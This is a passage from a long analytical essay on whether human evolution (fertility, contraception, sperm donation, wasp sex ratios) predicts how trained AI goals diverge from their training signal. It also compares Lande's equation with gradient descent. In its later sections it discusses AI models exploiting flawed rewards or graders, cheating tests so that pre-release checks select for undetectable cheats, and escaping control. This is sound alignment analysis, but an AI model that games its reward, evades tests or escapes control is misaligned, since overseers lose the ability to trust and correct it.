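One of their examples is incest avoidance. The children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful allele, but people can't perceive relatedness directly. For most of human history, children who grew up together were usually siblings, and people seem to have a mechanism that dulls sexual interest in anyone they lived closely with in their first years. Unrelated children who grew up together in small groups in Israeli kibbutzim had little sexual interest in one another as adults. The mechanism was working as it always had, but it led them to pass over suitable partners.

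Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against colleagues who explained behaviour by its present effect on fitness. Austin Hughes thought that any biological explanation of a widespread behaviour had to take this form. Robin Dunbar suggested that the variety of animal societies follows from a single rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Someone who takes this approach to the kibbutz has to explain how avoiding one's childhood companions raises fitness, perhaps because strangers are easier to deceive and so make more manageable spouses. Tooby and Cosmides complain that a researcher can always find such a story. They think people confuse two processes, assuming that because selection favours whatever raises fitness, organisms must be striving for fitness too. Alex Turner rejected the same inference in the debate over AI.

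Donald Symons, another anthropologist, took their side in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990). He compared a mind whose only principle was to maximize fitness to a chess program whose only rule was "win", which wouldn't tell it which move to make. Chess programs have since come closer to this. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and learned from the results of games against itself, but it needed millions of games. No animal can live millions of lives to find out which habits leave the most descendants. Over many generations, selection favored the habits that left more descendants, and animals inherit the results as tastes, fears and attachments.

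Symons also describes the Efe, foragers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back the same day for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Men who smoked tended to own less, and men who owned less were less likely to obtain wives. Symons did not find the smoking puzzling, since these drugs act on brains that evolved without them, but anyone who assumes that people maximize fitness has to look for a hidden benefit.

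### Where the maximizing assumption works

Yet biologists have made some of their most accurate predictions by treating animals as if they maximized fitness. The best known of these predictions concern the sex ratios of parasitic wasps, including the jewel wasp. A female jewel wasp lays her eggs on fly pupae and controls the sex of each egg by fertilizing it or not. Her sons mate near where they emerge, and the mated females then fly away.

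In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how many sons such a mother should have. If she is the only mother on the patch, her sons compete only with one another, so she needs just enough of them to fertilize her daughters. If n unrelated mothers share the patch, her sons can also mate with other mothers' daughters. When all the mothers do the same thing, the best share of sons is

(n − 1) / 2n

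With two mothers, the best share of sons is a quarter. Suppose each lays 20 eggs, of which 5 become sons and 15 become daughters. We can score a mother by adding her daughters to the matings her sons obtain, so each scores 15 + 15 = 30. If one switches to 6 sons while the other stays at 5, she has 14 daughters and her sons get 6/11 of the 29 matings, for a total of 29.8. Switching to 4 sons also gives her 29.8, so she does best with 5. Inbreeding and the wasps' unusual inheritance lower the best share slightly, to about 21 per cent for two mothers. Jewel wasps lay few sons when alone and a larger share of sons when other mothers are present, much as Hamilton predicted.

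The wasps do this by responding to cues. David Shuker and Stuart West reported in 2004 that a jewel wasp increases her share of sons mainly when she finds another female's eggs on the host, and to a lesser extent when she only meets other females. She doesn't adjust to everything that affects her fitness. A female who has mated with her brother should lay slightly fewer sons, because inbreeding makes her more closely related to her daughters, but in experiments jewel wasps ignored whether their mate was a brother.

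Describing organisms as fitness maximizers also works well for birds. According to Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, many studies show that birds adjust the number of eggs they lay to changing conditions in ways that tend to maximize the number of surviving young. Tooby and Cosmides can accept all this, because they allow biologists to treat organisms as maximizers in models. A wasp that follows good cues in familiar surroundings will do nearly what a maximizer would do. Describing it as a cue follower and describing it as a maximizer lead to different predictions when the surroundings change faster than selection can respond.

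### How many children people have

Human surroundings have changed faster than those of almost any other animal, and people can also understand what fitness is. In rich countries, most couples have two children or fewer, though they could feed more. Symons points out that they know they could, since everyone has heard of ordinary couples with very large families, yet few people copy them.

Small families might still maximize fitness if they give each child a better start. A couple with two well-educated children could then have more grandchildren than a couple with six. Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues tested this with data from 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, surveyed between 1990 and 1993. Children from larger families got less education and earned less, but the more children a man had, the more grandchildren he had. Kaplan and his colleagues conclude that modern fertility does not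 maximize fitness.

The benefits of wealth might take longer to appear. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, looked for them over several generations in Sweden. They traced 98 per cent of the babies born alive at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to find all their descendants born by the end of 2009. This left 13,672 people to study. To estimate each person's fitness, they predicted how many more children every living descendant would have. They counted half of that number for a child of the original person, a quarter for a grandchild, and so on.

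Small families helped descendants to prosper. Babies who grew up in families of seven or more later had school marks a third of a standard deviation lower than those from families of one or two. Effects on education and income lasted through the parents' great-grandchildren. But a small family did not make later generations more likely to survive or marry, or lead them to have more children. The Uppsala babies had 1.7 children on average. Their estimated fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children they had, even in the largest families, so the number that would have maximized their fitness was far above 1.7.

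Couples who have seven children may differ from the rest in health or in fondness for children, so a given couple might not have gained as much from a seventh child as the graph suggests. The study also covers one generation from one part of a country with a generous welfare state. Still, it followed families long enough to test fairly for a delayed benefit, and found none.

Having fewer children has reduced fitness less in other conditions. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, studied families in pre-industrial Finland. Landowning women gained more grandchildren the more births they had. For landless women, the gain seems to have tailed off beyond about seven births, presumably because they could not provide for so many children.

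Kaplan and colleagues explain modern fertility by mechanisms that suited foragers. When nearly all wealth was food, a woman's body could convert it into children, since a well-fed mother conceives again sooner. Money and land have no such direct effect on ovulation. Parents also evolved to invest more in their children when skills brought better returns. In a wage economy, schooling keeps bringing returns for many years, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. They also spend longer on their own education and start having children later, and some are then too old to have as many as they wanted. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists another explanation, called "adaptive lag", in which modern contraception separated sex from reproduction and selection has not caught up. In both explanations, low fertility results from responses that evolved under conditions that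 no longer hold.

### Whether selection will raise fertility again

If the wish for a large family is partly heritable, people who want one will pass that wish on to more children. The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of how fast this could raise family size. When the trait is the number of children itself, the selection differential is the variance in family size divided by the average. If both are 1.7, the selection differential is 1, and with a heritability of 0.2, average family size rises by 0.2 children per generation. Two generations would take it from 1.7 to 2.1, about the level that keeps a population stable.

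Jason Collins and Lionel Page published a more careful version in 2019. They added heritable fertility to the United Nations' population forecasts and found that fertility in rich countries would rise again. But such a calculation leaves out new customs that might lower fertility. In 2014, Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist had modelled family size as part of a lifestyle that people learn from their parents and others. They too found that fertility should recover, unless new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing quickly, as has roughly been the case for the last 150 years.

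Even a full recovery might not produce people who want fitness itself. Selection could instead strengthen a love of babies, a sense of religious duty to have them, or a dislike of taking pills. Paul Christiano thought that further selection would strengthen people's desire for fit grandchildren, and he may be right. But that desire is still a proxy for fitness, and whether it remains a good one depends on future inventions.

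### Sperm donors

Raising a child takes years of work, so it isn't surprising that people who also want other things stop at two. Sperm donors avoid nearly all of that work. In 2023 a Dutch court barred a man who had fathered at least 550 children from donating to more prospective parents. Yet hardly anyone tries to do what he did. One participant in the debate over AI put the number of serial donors at a few hundred among billions of people.

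Clinic rules partly explain why men don't father more children through sperm donation, since clinics turn away many applicants and often limit how many families can use one donor. But the rules don't explain why some clinics have to advertise and pay for donors. A man who wanted only to spread his genes would donate without payment, offer to pay, and campaign against the limits. Most men know that donation produces children, so ignorance doesn't explain their reluctance either. Sperm banks didn't exist in our ancestors' time, so selection had no opportunity to give men a strong desire to donate to them.

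Shoshannah Tekofsky, a writer on AI, argued in 2022 that some people do maximize fitness. They choose partners for their health and parenting, give up careers that would interfere with a family, and make every big decision with future children in mind. She expected such people to become the majority, because the desire for sex no longer produces many children by itself. She also wrote that her first pregnancy made her feel part of an organism that spans generations.

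A critic replied that this change was evidence against her, because someone who had been maximizing inclusive fitness would have cared about her cousins and their children in proportion to their relatedness before she became pregnant. Tekofsky had also mentioned fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm, and another critic answered that even they didn't spend their considerable savings on surrogate mothers. Tekofsky then withdrew her claim and said she had been using "optimizer" in an everyday sense. Her examples do show that some people want children much more than others do, and selection could act on that difference if it is heritable.

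### The argument from contraception

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, adopted Tooby and Cosmides's idea that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximize fitness. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, he points out that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to scarce, valuable food but now leads us to ice cream. He compares this to a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't change shape to fit a flat-head screw even though its designer meant it to turn screws.

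In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why selection didn't give people fitness as their only goal. For millions of years, no brain could have worked out that eating apples in autumn leads to offspring the following summer, but a gene that made apples taste good was useful straight away. When our ancestors began to plan ahead, they planned how to get more of what they already liked. This required a much smaller change than replacing those likings with one abstract goal, and nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness until the twentieth century. Unlike Symons, Yudkowsky thinks that a creature with fitness as its only goal is possible in principle, and that selection might produce one if it acted on intelligent beings for long enough.

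Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bring the argument to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has roughly these premises:

1. Natural selection favoured our ancestors' genes only for their effect on inclusive fitness.
2. The people it produced want many other things, and hardly anyone wants fitness itself.
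3. As people became more capable, they found ways to get what they want that do little or nothing for their fitness, such as contraception and sweeteners without calories.
4. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the relevant ways.

They conclude that a trained AI will probably want things its developers did not intend, and that the difference will matter more as the AI becomes more capable.

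Critics have attacked every premise. Kaj Sotala's objection to the first, discussed earlier with Leo Gao's reply, is that selection favours a changing series of traits. Quintin Pope, among others, denies the fourth because gradient descent works so differently from evolution.

The second premise has the best support. Besides the evidence on families and donors, Soares offers a thought experiment in which someone proposes to kill you and use your atoms to build a being that would spread your genes as effectively as those atoms could. A fitness-maximizer would accept at once, but almost everyone else would be horrified. He also asks parents whether they would stop loving their children if the children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes. Thought experiments are weak evidence about what people would actually do, but the evidence from sperm banks concerns real behavior and supports the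 same conclusion.

### Whether people still want what selection favoured

Sotala mainly objects to the third premise, or at least to a common version of it, in which the desire for sex produced children until contraception broke the connection. Sotala replies that sex alone was never enough to leave surviving offspring. A newborn dies unless someone looks after it for years, so people must also have evolved to want children and to care for them.

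Our ancestors could also limit their families without contraceptives. Sotala cites studies of foragers who abandoned or killed newborns they could not support. The Aché of Paraguay did this to about a fifth of their children, and 54 of 141 recorded births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Foragers, who have to carry their young children from camp to camp, tend to want fewer children than farmers, whose children soon start to work. Sotala concludes that people have always weighed children against other desires, and that the balance depends on how they live. Most people still choose to have children. In a 2022 survey, 22 per cent of respondents had no children and didn't want any.

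This is a good correction to the history, and it makes the condom a poor symbol for the whole argument. But choosing to raise fewer children can have different consequences in different conditions. A forager who could carry only one small child might have lost both if she had tried to keep two, so abandoning the newborn could increase the number who survived. In twentieth-century Uppsala, nearly all children survived, and parents who had fewer children had fewer descendants. Parents' desires may not have changed, but they now led to far fewer descendants than were possible.

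Gao similarly replied that the argument requires only that people's old desires have different results in a new environment, not that people have acquired new ones. Sotala agreed with this version. He objected to a stronger one, that the human case gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its training goal until the behaviour is practically unrecognizable. Human behaviour hasn't changed that much, since most people still want children and go to great trouble to raise them.

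### Whether human numbers show success

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks the argument gets the result of evolution backwards. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he judges evolution by its results instead of by what people think about. He puts the human population, now more than 8 billion, at over 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led a species to lose interest in reproducing, he would expect to find the ruined cities of extinct, clever dinosaurs or elephants. He also thinks individual lapses don't matter much, because people who want children will replace those who don't.

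A critic answered in the comments that selection makes a gene more common relative to its alternatives rather than maximizing the size of a population. This can happen even if the whole species shrinks, as when trees replaced bushes. By that standard, people who could have more children and choose not to are failing to spread their genes. Cannell replied that the exact measure didn't matter, because humans were not a failure by any reasonable measure.

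Cannell is right that creatures can do very well by pursuing proxies. Symons reports a more modest version of this point from Tooby, who remarked that people can't have behaved too badly for their fitness since farming began, because there are so many more of them. But a large population doesn't show that its members are still using their abilities to leave more descendants. Human numbers grew so much mainly because fewer children died while parents went on having large families. Since the 1960s, average fertility worldwide has fallen from about five children per woman to little more than two, and it has fallen furthest in many of the richest countries.

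The missing ruins are also weak evidence. As far as we know, only one species has ever built cities. The lack of ruins suggests that such species are rare, but it doesn't show what usually happens to them.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Soares thinks that much of this argument comes from confusing two separate claims. The weaker claim, which he regards as uncontroversial, is that people don't literally maximize inclusive fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things. The stronger claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness, the future would not be very good. Parents' love for their children doesn't contradict the weaker claim, and Soares thinks it doesn't refute the stronger one either.

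His reason is that two similar goals can lead to similar actions when options are limited, but to very different actions when there are more options. For most of history, loving one's children and spreading one's genes led to much the same behaviour. A parent who could use technology to give their children long, happy lives without DNA might gladly do so, and would then pass on no genes.

The human evidence establishes the weaker claim but supports the stronger one less well, because the gap so far is moderate. The Uppsala cohort had far fewer children than would have maximized their fitness, but most did have children. Whether a gap of that size would be a disaster in an AI depends on how much the AI controls. When one couple has a small family, other couples can still have large ones, and later generations may inherit more from the large families. This correction would be missing if a single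 AI, or many copies of one, made most of the important decisions.

### What this means for the dispute over graders

Turner expected that the products of selection would not necessarily aim at the criterion they were selected for, and people are an example. Many people now understand inclusive fitness, and learning about it has not made them want it. But Hamilton only worked out the theory in 1964, so selection has had barely three generations to act on what people do with the knowledge, and only a small fraction of people have had it. A language model can read about its own training before reinforcement learning begins, so training can favour models that use what they know to get reward. Christiano worried about this case, and human evolution provides almost no evidence about it.

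People also resemble Rohin Shah's almost-value-child, who learned to love difficult courses and got worse and worse grades. Our ancestors' desires for status, comfort and thriving children usually went with having many descendants. People now pursue those things with far more skill and often have fewer descendants as a result, though they aren't trying to cheat any measure. Turner hoped for agents that care about the goal itself. Parental love is perhaps the closest result of selection to this, but a devoted parent may put all their effort into two children and not want a third.

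When a reward is flawed, developers benefit if the model doesn't take it as a goal, since a model that pursued the reward could exploit the flaw. But correcting the reward won't by itself change the behaviour of a model that is indifferent to it. The developers would have to notice that the model's goals differ slightly from what they intended, and then train it again.

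## How gradient descent differs from natural selection

The evidence from pigs, wasps and people applies to AI only as far as training works like natural selection. The equation biologists use to predict how traits evolve is much like the rule for gradient descent, and in some simplified cases mutation and training follow the same path. But some differences between the two processes make exploitation more likely in AI, and others make it less likely.

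### Lande's equation

In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande worked out how one generation of selection changes the average traits of a population. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* describes his equation as the key theoretical tool for studying how such traits evolve. In words,

change in average traits = G × slope of the log of average fitness

The rule for gradient descent has the same form:

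change in parameters = −ε × slope of the loss

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A population's average traits | One network's parameters |
| Direction | Up the slope of log average fitness | Down the slope of the loss |
| Size of the step | G, the genetic variances and covariances | ε, the learning rate |

With a single trait, G is the additive genetic variance, and Lande's equation is the breeder's equation in another form. In the pig example, the breeding animals weighed 10 kg more than the herd average. The slope is this selection differential divided by the variance in weight, 10/100, or 0.1 per kilogram. G is 40 kg², so the herd's average weight rises by 40 × 0.1 = 4 kg, as before.

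With several traits, G is a grid of numbers with the traits' genetic variances on the diagonal and the covariances between traits everywhere else, as *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* explains. In the herd where genes for fat also reduced meat, the variances were 10 for meat and 30 for fat, and the covariance was −15. The farmer chose pigs by total weight, so the slope was 0.1 for both traits. Meat changed by 10 × 0.1 = 1 kg directly and by −15 × 0.1 = −1.5 kg through its link with fat, a net loss of 0.5 kg. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* also divides the evolution of flowers into direct and indirect responses.

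The grid can therefore move a trait against its own slope. Plain gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same ε, so it would have increased both meat and fat. Selection also needs genetic variation. If every pig had the same genes, G would be zero and the herd would not respond to selection, however steep the slope. Gradient descent doesn't need variation, because it calculates the slope from a single network.

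The simple form of Lande's equation also assumes that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on the traits of those around it. In the forest, fitness did depend on neighbors' traits, so trees spread while average fitness fell. Gradient descent on a fixed loss can't steadily increase the loss in this way if its steps are small enough.

### Proofs of equivalence

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, trained neural networks without calculating the gradient of the loss. Their program adds a small random number to every parameter. If the loss doesn't rise, the program keeps the change. If the loss rises by Δ, the program keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔ) and otherwise undoes it. A larger β makes the program less likely to keep a change that raises the loss.

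They proved that, as the mutations get smaller, the average of many such runs follows gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of the mutations. In the toy model of flat prices, a σ of 0.01 and a β of 2 would give a learning rate of 0.0001, a thousandth of the one used there. This happens because a very small patch of the loss surface is close to a tilted plane. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, and the program rejects some of those that go uphill, so the average of the remaining mutations points straight downhill.

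Whitelam and colleagues checked this by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs strayed from the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs of a network with 90 parameters stayed close to it. For a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was almost the same network that gradient descent produced. The results no longer matched when the mutations were too large, and the proof doesn't cover populations of networks that interact.

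The program can follow the same average path as gradient descent but progress more slowly. Suppose it accepts only mutations that don't raise the loss. In a network with a billion parameters, an accepted mutation then moves the parameters about 40,000 times as far in total as it moves them downhill, whereas gradient descent moves them directly downhill.

Daniel Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, objects that the acceptance rule comes from statistical physics, not biology. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic had already started from a population genetics model in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*. They found that in a limiting case the model matches stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of data at each step. Grimmer's *Direct From Darwin* (2026) extends the connection to a wider family of training methods.

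He considers a large population that reproduces without sex. Each offspring inherits a list of numbers with small random changes. Grimmer follows one lineage and shows that, while its members differ only a little,

change in the lineage's average = its variance × slope of log fitness

The variance thus acts as the learning rate. Mutation keeps increasing it, however, and the formula fails once it gets too large. Grimmer therefore follows only a randomly chosen part of the lineage in each generation. The average of that part differs by chance from the average of the whole, and the variance of this random shift must be

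variance added by mutation − change in the lineage's variance

If mutation adds 0.01 and the lineage's variance stays at 0.05, the shift has a variance of 0.01. If Grimmer instead reduces the lineage's variance to 0.03, the shift has a variance of 0.03. Gradient descent with exactly this much noise faithfully simulates the evolving lineage. Many training methods do the same with the noise added, although Adam, one of the most widely used, also needs a small alteration.

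Grimmer's proof leaves out sex, so it doesn't cover genes that spread by biasing meiosis. It also assumes that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on what other organisms are like, so it doesn't cover the forest. A critic of a similar proof complained that such results are less surprising than they sound. A method that uses only local information and treats all directions alike has to move along the slope, because nothing else singles out a direction. By that standard, almost every optimization method is equivalent to gradient descent.

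Even so, the proofs support Rohin Shah on one point, because they hold for any loss, including a mistaken one. Sims's simulated creatures scored higher with each small increase in height, so gradient descent would also have moved towards tall bodies that fall over.

### Changing every parameter at once

Gradient descent differs from mutation and selection in more than speed. Suppose a network contains two copies of a module, and another part of the network spoils the output whenever the copies disagree. This arrangement protects the modules against large mutations, but it may not protect them against gradient descent.

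Let a and b be the settings of the two copies. Both are 1, the best value for both is 3, and the loss is

½(a − 3)² + ½(b − 3)² + 4(a − b)²

A mutation that raises only a to 2 increases the loss from 4 to 6.5, so selection removes it. Raising both to 2 would reduce the loss to 1. But if each mutation arises independently in one offspring in 1,000, both appear together in only one in a million.

Gradient descent does not have this difficulty. Where the copies agree, the penalty for disagreement is flat, so it adds nothing to the slope of the loss, which is −2 for each copy. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves both copies to 1.2 and reduces the loss to 3.24. Further steps raise both towards 3 and keep them equal.

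Small mutations can also overcome this protection. Raising a alone to 1.1 reduces the loss to about 3.85, and b can increase later. This agrees with the proof by Whitelam and colleagues, which applies only when mutations are small. Still, being hard to change one piece at a time doesn't protect a part of a network from gradient descent, so exploitation by a part is less likely in training than in evolution.

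Gradient descent changes all parameters at once, so the search can coordinate billions of tiny changes that together exploit a flaw in the criterion. Blind mutation would take far longer to assemble them. But gradient descent needs a slope to follow. Grimmer imagines a maze in which fitness is the same everywhere in the corridors, zero in the walls and higher beyond a single exit. Gradient descent without noise never leaves its starting point, while a population spreads along the corridors by mutation and eventually gets out.

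Reinforcement learning restores some of this blind exploration, because the model tries different actions. A cheat that a model tries once in 10,000 attempts will turn up about 100 times in a million attempts. The cheat can first occur without training having followed a smooth path through the parameters toward it.

### Genomes that build learning brains

Gradient descent directly sets the parameters of the network that people will use, while natural selection affects the connections in a brain only indirectly. Selection changes how common different genes are, the genes help to build a brain, and the brain then changes as it learns. The human genome has about three billion letters and a brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so the genome couldn't list each connection individually.

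*Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* (Grimmer) presents the two processes as an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a network learns from data, as an animal does during its life. The outer loop resets the network and adjusts its starting parameters or its way of learning, much as selection favours young animals that learn useful skills quickly. Standard training has no outer loop of this kind, because engineers choose the learning method.

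Grimmer estimates that a line of our ancestors heard about 730 billion words over 100,000 years. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens. But the words our ancestors heard could influence selection only by affecting survival and reproduction, while gradient descent adjusted GPT-3's parameters to predict each token.

Quintin Pope, Alex Turner's collaborator, argues that this two-level arrangement makes evolution a poor guide to AI. He was arguing against the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's prediction that AI systems will suddenly become capable in many fields at once while the methods that kept them safe stop working. People who expect this often cite human history, in which brains evolved slowly for millions of years and civilization then grew very quickly.

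Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes that jump to culture, through which people began to pass on some of what they learned. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species, that learning is lost when the animal dies. Even if human culture preserves only one part in 10,000, Pope calculates that it advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

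To repeat it for the same reasons, Pope says, AI developers would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately build a learner inside their training process, with a training signal that makes no mention of human values.
2. Give that learner about a billion times more optimization than the process that shapes it.
3. Let it run without supervision or intervention.

He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other manufacturers learn nothing from them about fuel tank safety. Developers also have little reason to copy evolution's two-level arrangement. One two-level method used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop, but other researchers later removed nearly all of that computing and got about the same performance.

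Pope applies the same reasoning to values. The brains of people today learned from birth in the modern world, so he regards ancient and modern people as the results of different training runs. Any difference in their behavior is therefore not a case of one trained system going wrong when it meets new inputs.

This is right about brains but not about genomes. Selection under ancient conditions produced the genome that gives a modern child a taste for sugar, and those conditions have changed. The contraception argument is about what that genome leads people to want. Pope has a good reason to compare an AI with a person, since training produces a network with its connections already set. But the comparison weakens the argument from evolution without showing that an AI's goals will match its developers'.

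Gradient descent's lack of an outer loop affects exploitation by the product in two ways. Developers can directly reward the behaviour they want, instead of hoping that a learning system will acquire it later, so a model may stay closer to the intended goal than people have stayed to fitness. But once a model has any idea of a score, gradient descent can also directly strengthen the goal of increasing it. Selection on genes had no comparable way to give our ancestors the goal of inclusive fitness.

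### Replies to Pope

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He asks readers to imagine that civilization had taken millions of years to develop and that people consciously pursued their genetic fitness. He argues that anyone would find that history reassuring about AI, so our actual history must count as evidence in the other direction.

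Pope replied that such a world would contradict most of what he believes about optimization. He thought human history would have contained a jump whether or not there is a general tendency towards jumps that also affects AI, so the jump isn't evidence for or against that tendency.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance that a general tendency towards jumps exists. If it does, the chance of a jump in human history is 99 per cent, and if it doesn't, the chance is still 90 per cent because of culture. Seeing the jump then raises the probability of the tendency from 50 to only 52 per cent, though seeing no jump would have lowered it to 9 per cent. So Mowshowitz is right that human history is evidence, but it is very weak evidence if Pope's account of culture is right. That account may be too simple, because songbirds learn songs from older birds and chimpanzees learn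 to use tools from one another, yet neither has had a comparable jump.

Mowshowitz also thought the three conditions were too narrow. He argued that a learner might escape control without being a billion times faster than the process that trained it, and without anyone building it deliberately. Pope answered that his list covered only jumps with the same cause as the human one. He accepts in his essay that AI could advance very quickly in other ways, by doing AI research or by collecting its own training data. This answers the criticism of the list, but it limits the assurances he can give about AI.

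Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, raised a different objection. He said the language models of 2023 could not learn by themselves as people and AlphaZero can, but he expected later systems to do so. Pope replied that a system can only teach itself if it can tell its good outputs from its bad ones. In chess the rules determine who won, and in mathematics a program can check a proof. In most other fields, he thought, the scores used to judge outputs would eventually stop tracking real quality, and the learning would stop helping. Pope meant this as a limit on how fast AI can improve, but Shah expects the same of a search with a flawed grader.

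A later commenter on Pope's essay suggested that long chains of thought, the written steps a model works through before it answers, had brought the two-level arrangement back. A model may learn a good deal from these steps that it loses when the task ends. Another commenter pointed out that training can respond to the contents of the steps as well as to the final answer, and that the model keeps its parameters for the next task. Evolution can't record an animal's thoughts in its offspring's genes. The resemblance is therefore partial, and it would be closer if developers rewarded only final answers.

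### Learning within a lifetime

Pope and Turner prefer to compare training with learning inside one brain. Brain circuits produce reward signals, for example when a child eats something sweet, and these signals help shape what the child comes to value. In this comparison, the reward circuits correspond to the developers' reward function, and the child's values correspond to whatever goals the model acquires.

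A language model has more in common with a brain than with a genome. Brains and language models both learn by adjusting a large network of connections, both improve by predicting what comes next, and both learn from reward. The comparison with brains also supports Turner's view of reward, since most people, unlike many of Olds's rats, don't make the reward signal itself their goal.

Learning within a lifetime isn't a close match for AI training, however. Selection adjusted the brain's reward circuits over millions of years, removing versions that led to disastrous behaviour. Developers write a reward function much faster and may not know its faults. A child also has a body and limited power, and grows up among people who object to being cheated. Pope himself thinks learning within a lifetime is much more informative about AI than evolution is, but not especially informative.

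How much we can learn about AI from evolution also depends on how much of the mind is innate. Answering CuriousApe11's question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes said that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including the brain's architecture and reward function. He contrasted this view with that of Steven Pinker, Tooby and Cosmides, who he said give learning a smaller role, and he thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to their view. If genes specify most of our motives in detail, selection shaped those motives fairly directly, and the gap between them and fitness is more relevant to AI. If most motives are learned, we should pay more attention to the reward signals and experiences that produced them.

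One can accept Byrnes's account of the brain without sharing Pope's optimism. A learned value can differ from the reward that shaped it, as in Turner's hopeful cases, or from what a parent or developer intended, as in Shah's almost-value-child. The comparison makes both outcomes plausible but doesn't show how to get the first and avoid the second.

### Fixed and shifting targets

A wild population faces changing demands. Grimmer's example is a bird species whose successive generations might live in a desert, a swamp and a city, and so meet snakes, alligators and cars. A loss function usually stays the same throughout a training run, although each step may use different data.

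A fixed score gives exploits time to spread. If a trick gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring than their rivals, the ratio of carriers to rivals rises about 21,000-fold over 1,000 generations under the same score. If the trick instead helps in one generation and does equal harm in the next, the ratio returns to where it began. Charles Ofria's self-copying programs could evolve to recognize his test because he always gave them the same inputs.

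Training on a fixed loss therefore makes exploitation by the search more likely than training on one that varies. But varying the loss may encourage exploitation by the trained model. Although a habit that fools only one grader gains little when there are hundreds, a model that can infer from each task how the grader works can do well with all of them.

### Scores that can be wrong

The equivalence proofs treat a loss as log fitness with the sign reversed. That works for predicting the path of a search, but a person writes the loss and can make a mistake in it, which can't happen with reproduction in nature. The same mistake is possible in simulated evolution. In Grimmer's simulations the user writes the fitness function, so it could contain a bug even if the simulation of evolution were perfectly faithful.

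This difference most increases the chance of exploitation by the search in AI. It comes from using a score at all, so a pig breeder with a faulty scale has the same problem. Gradient descent just responds to the error more precisely, because each step follows the slope of the formula as someone wrote it.

Scores also go wrong in different ways. When a model learns to predict text, it is scored against the actual next word, which it can't influence. But developers usually want true and helpful answers, and the most likely next words may repeat a common mistake. A reward model is meant to score helpfulness itself, but it is easier to exploit. Developers may therefore have to accept a less reliable score to measure something closer to what they want.

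### People who can step in

In natural selection, no one is there to notice that a species has acquired an unwanted preference and undo the change, but developers can stop a training run, test the model, return to an earlier copy, and change the data or the reward.

Developers also have more direct control than a breeder does. Pope distinguishes white-box optimization, which uses a system's internal structure to work out how to change it, from black-box optimization, which only tries variants and measures the results. He says white-box optimization gives better control even when the person using it doesn't understand how the system works. Gradient descent is white-box because it calculates how each parameter affects the loss. It gives developers more control over whatever the loss measures, which increases both the benefit of a better loss and the damage a mistaken one can do.

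Testing a model before release can help a great deal, depending on how common cheating is. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of models that cheat and passes every honest one, and that developers discard any model that fails and train another. If half of all training runs produce a model that cheats, about 9 per cent of the models that pass will be cheats, but if 99 per cent of runs do, the figure rises to about 91 per cent. In that second case, the test has become another selection criterion, and developers are selecting for models that it can't catch.

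Pope expects developers to be able to fix problems as models improve. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capability, and predicts that none of the advances will conflict catastrophically with any of the techniques. For example, a method for training models on human feedback should still work when developers change how they balance a model's size against the amount of its training data. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on details of a network's internal structure. He also recommends measuring how much each advance interferes with each technique.

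Mowshowitz objects that this treats success on current models as a guide to much more capable ones, which is the point in dispute. Pope's list can't settle the dispute, since it consists of predictions about the techniques of 2023. The ability to run such tests is still an advantage over evolution, because it makes every kind of exploitation easier to correct, provided the tests reveal it and developers act on what they find.

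### The argument without evolution

Some people accept most of these differences but think that the worry about AI remains. They argue that we can't tell from a low loss alone how a model achieved it, or what the model will do in new circumstances. This argument doesn't rely on the comparison with evolution, so criticisms of that comparison don't affect it.

Two models can have the same training loss but make different predictions on new data. Suppose that every flat in the training data has one window per unit of area and a price of three times its area. One model predicts the price by multiplying the area by 3, and another by multiplying the number of windows by 3. Both have a training loss of zero, so the loss doesn't distinguish them. For a new flat of area 2 with four windows, the first model predicts a price of 6 and the second predicts 12.

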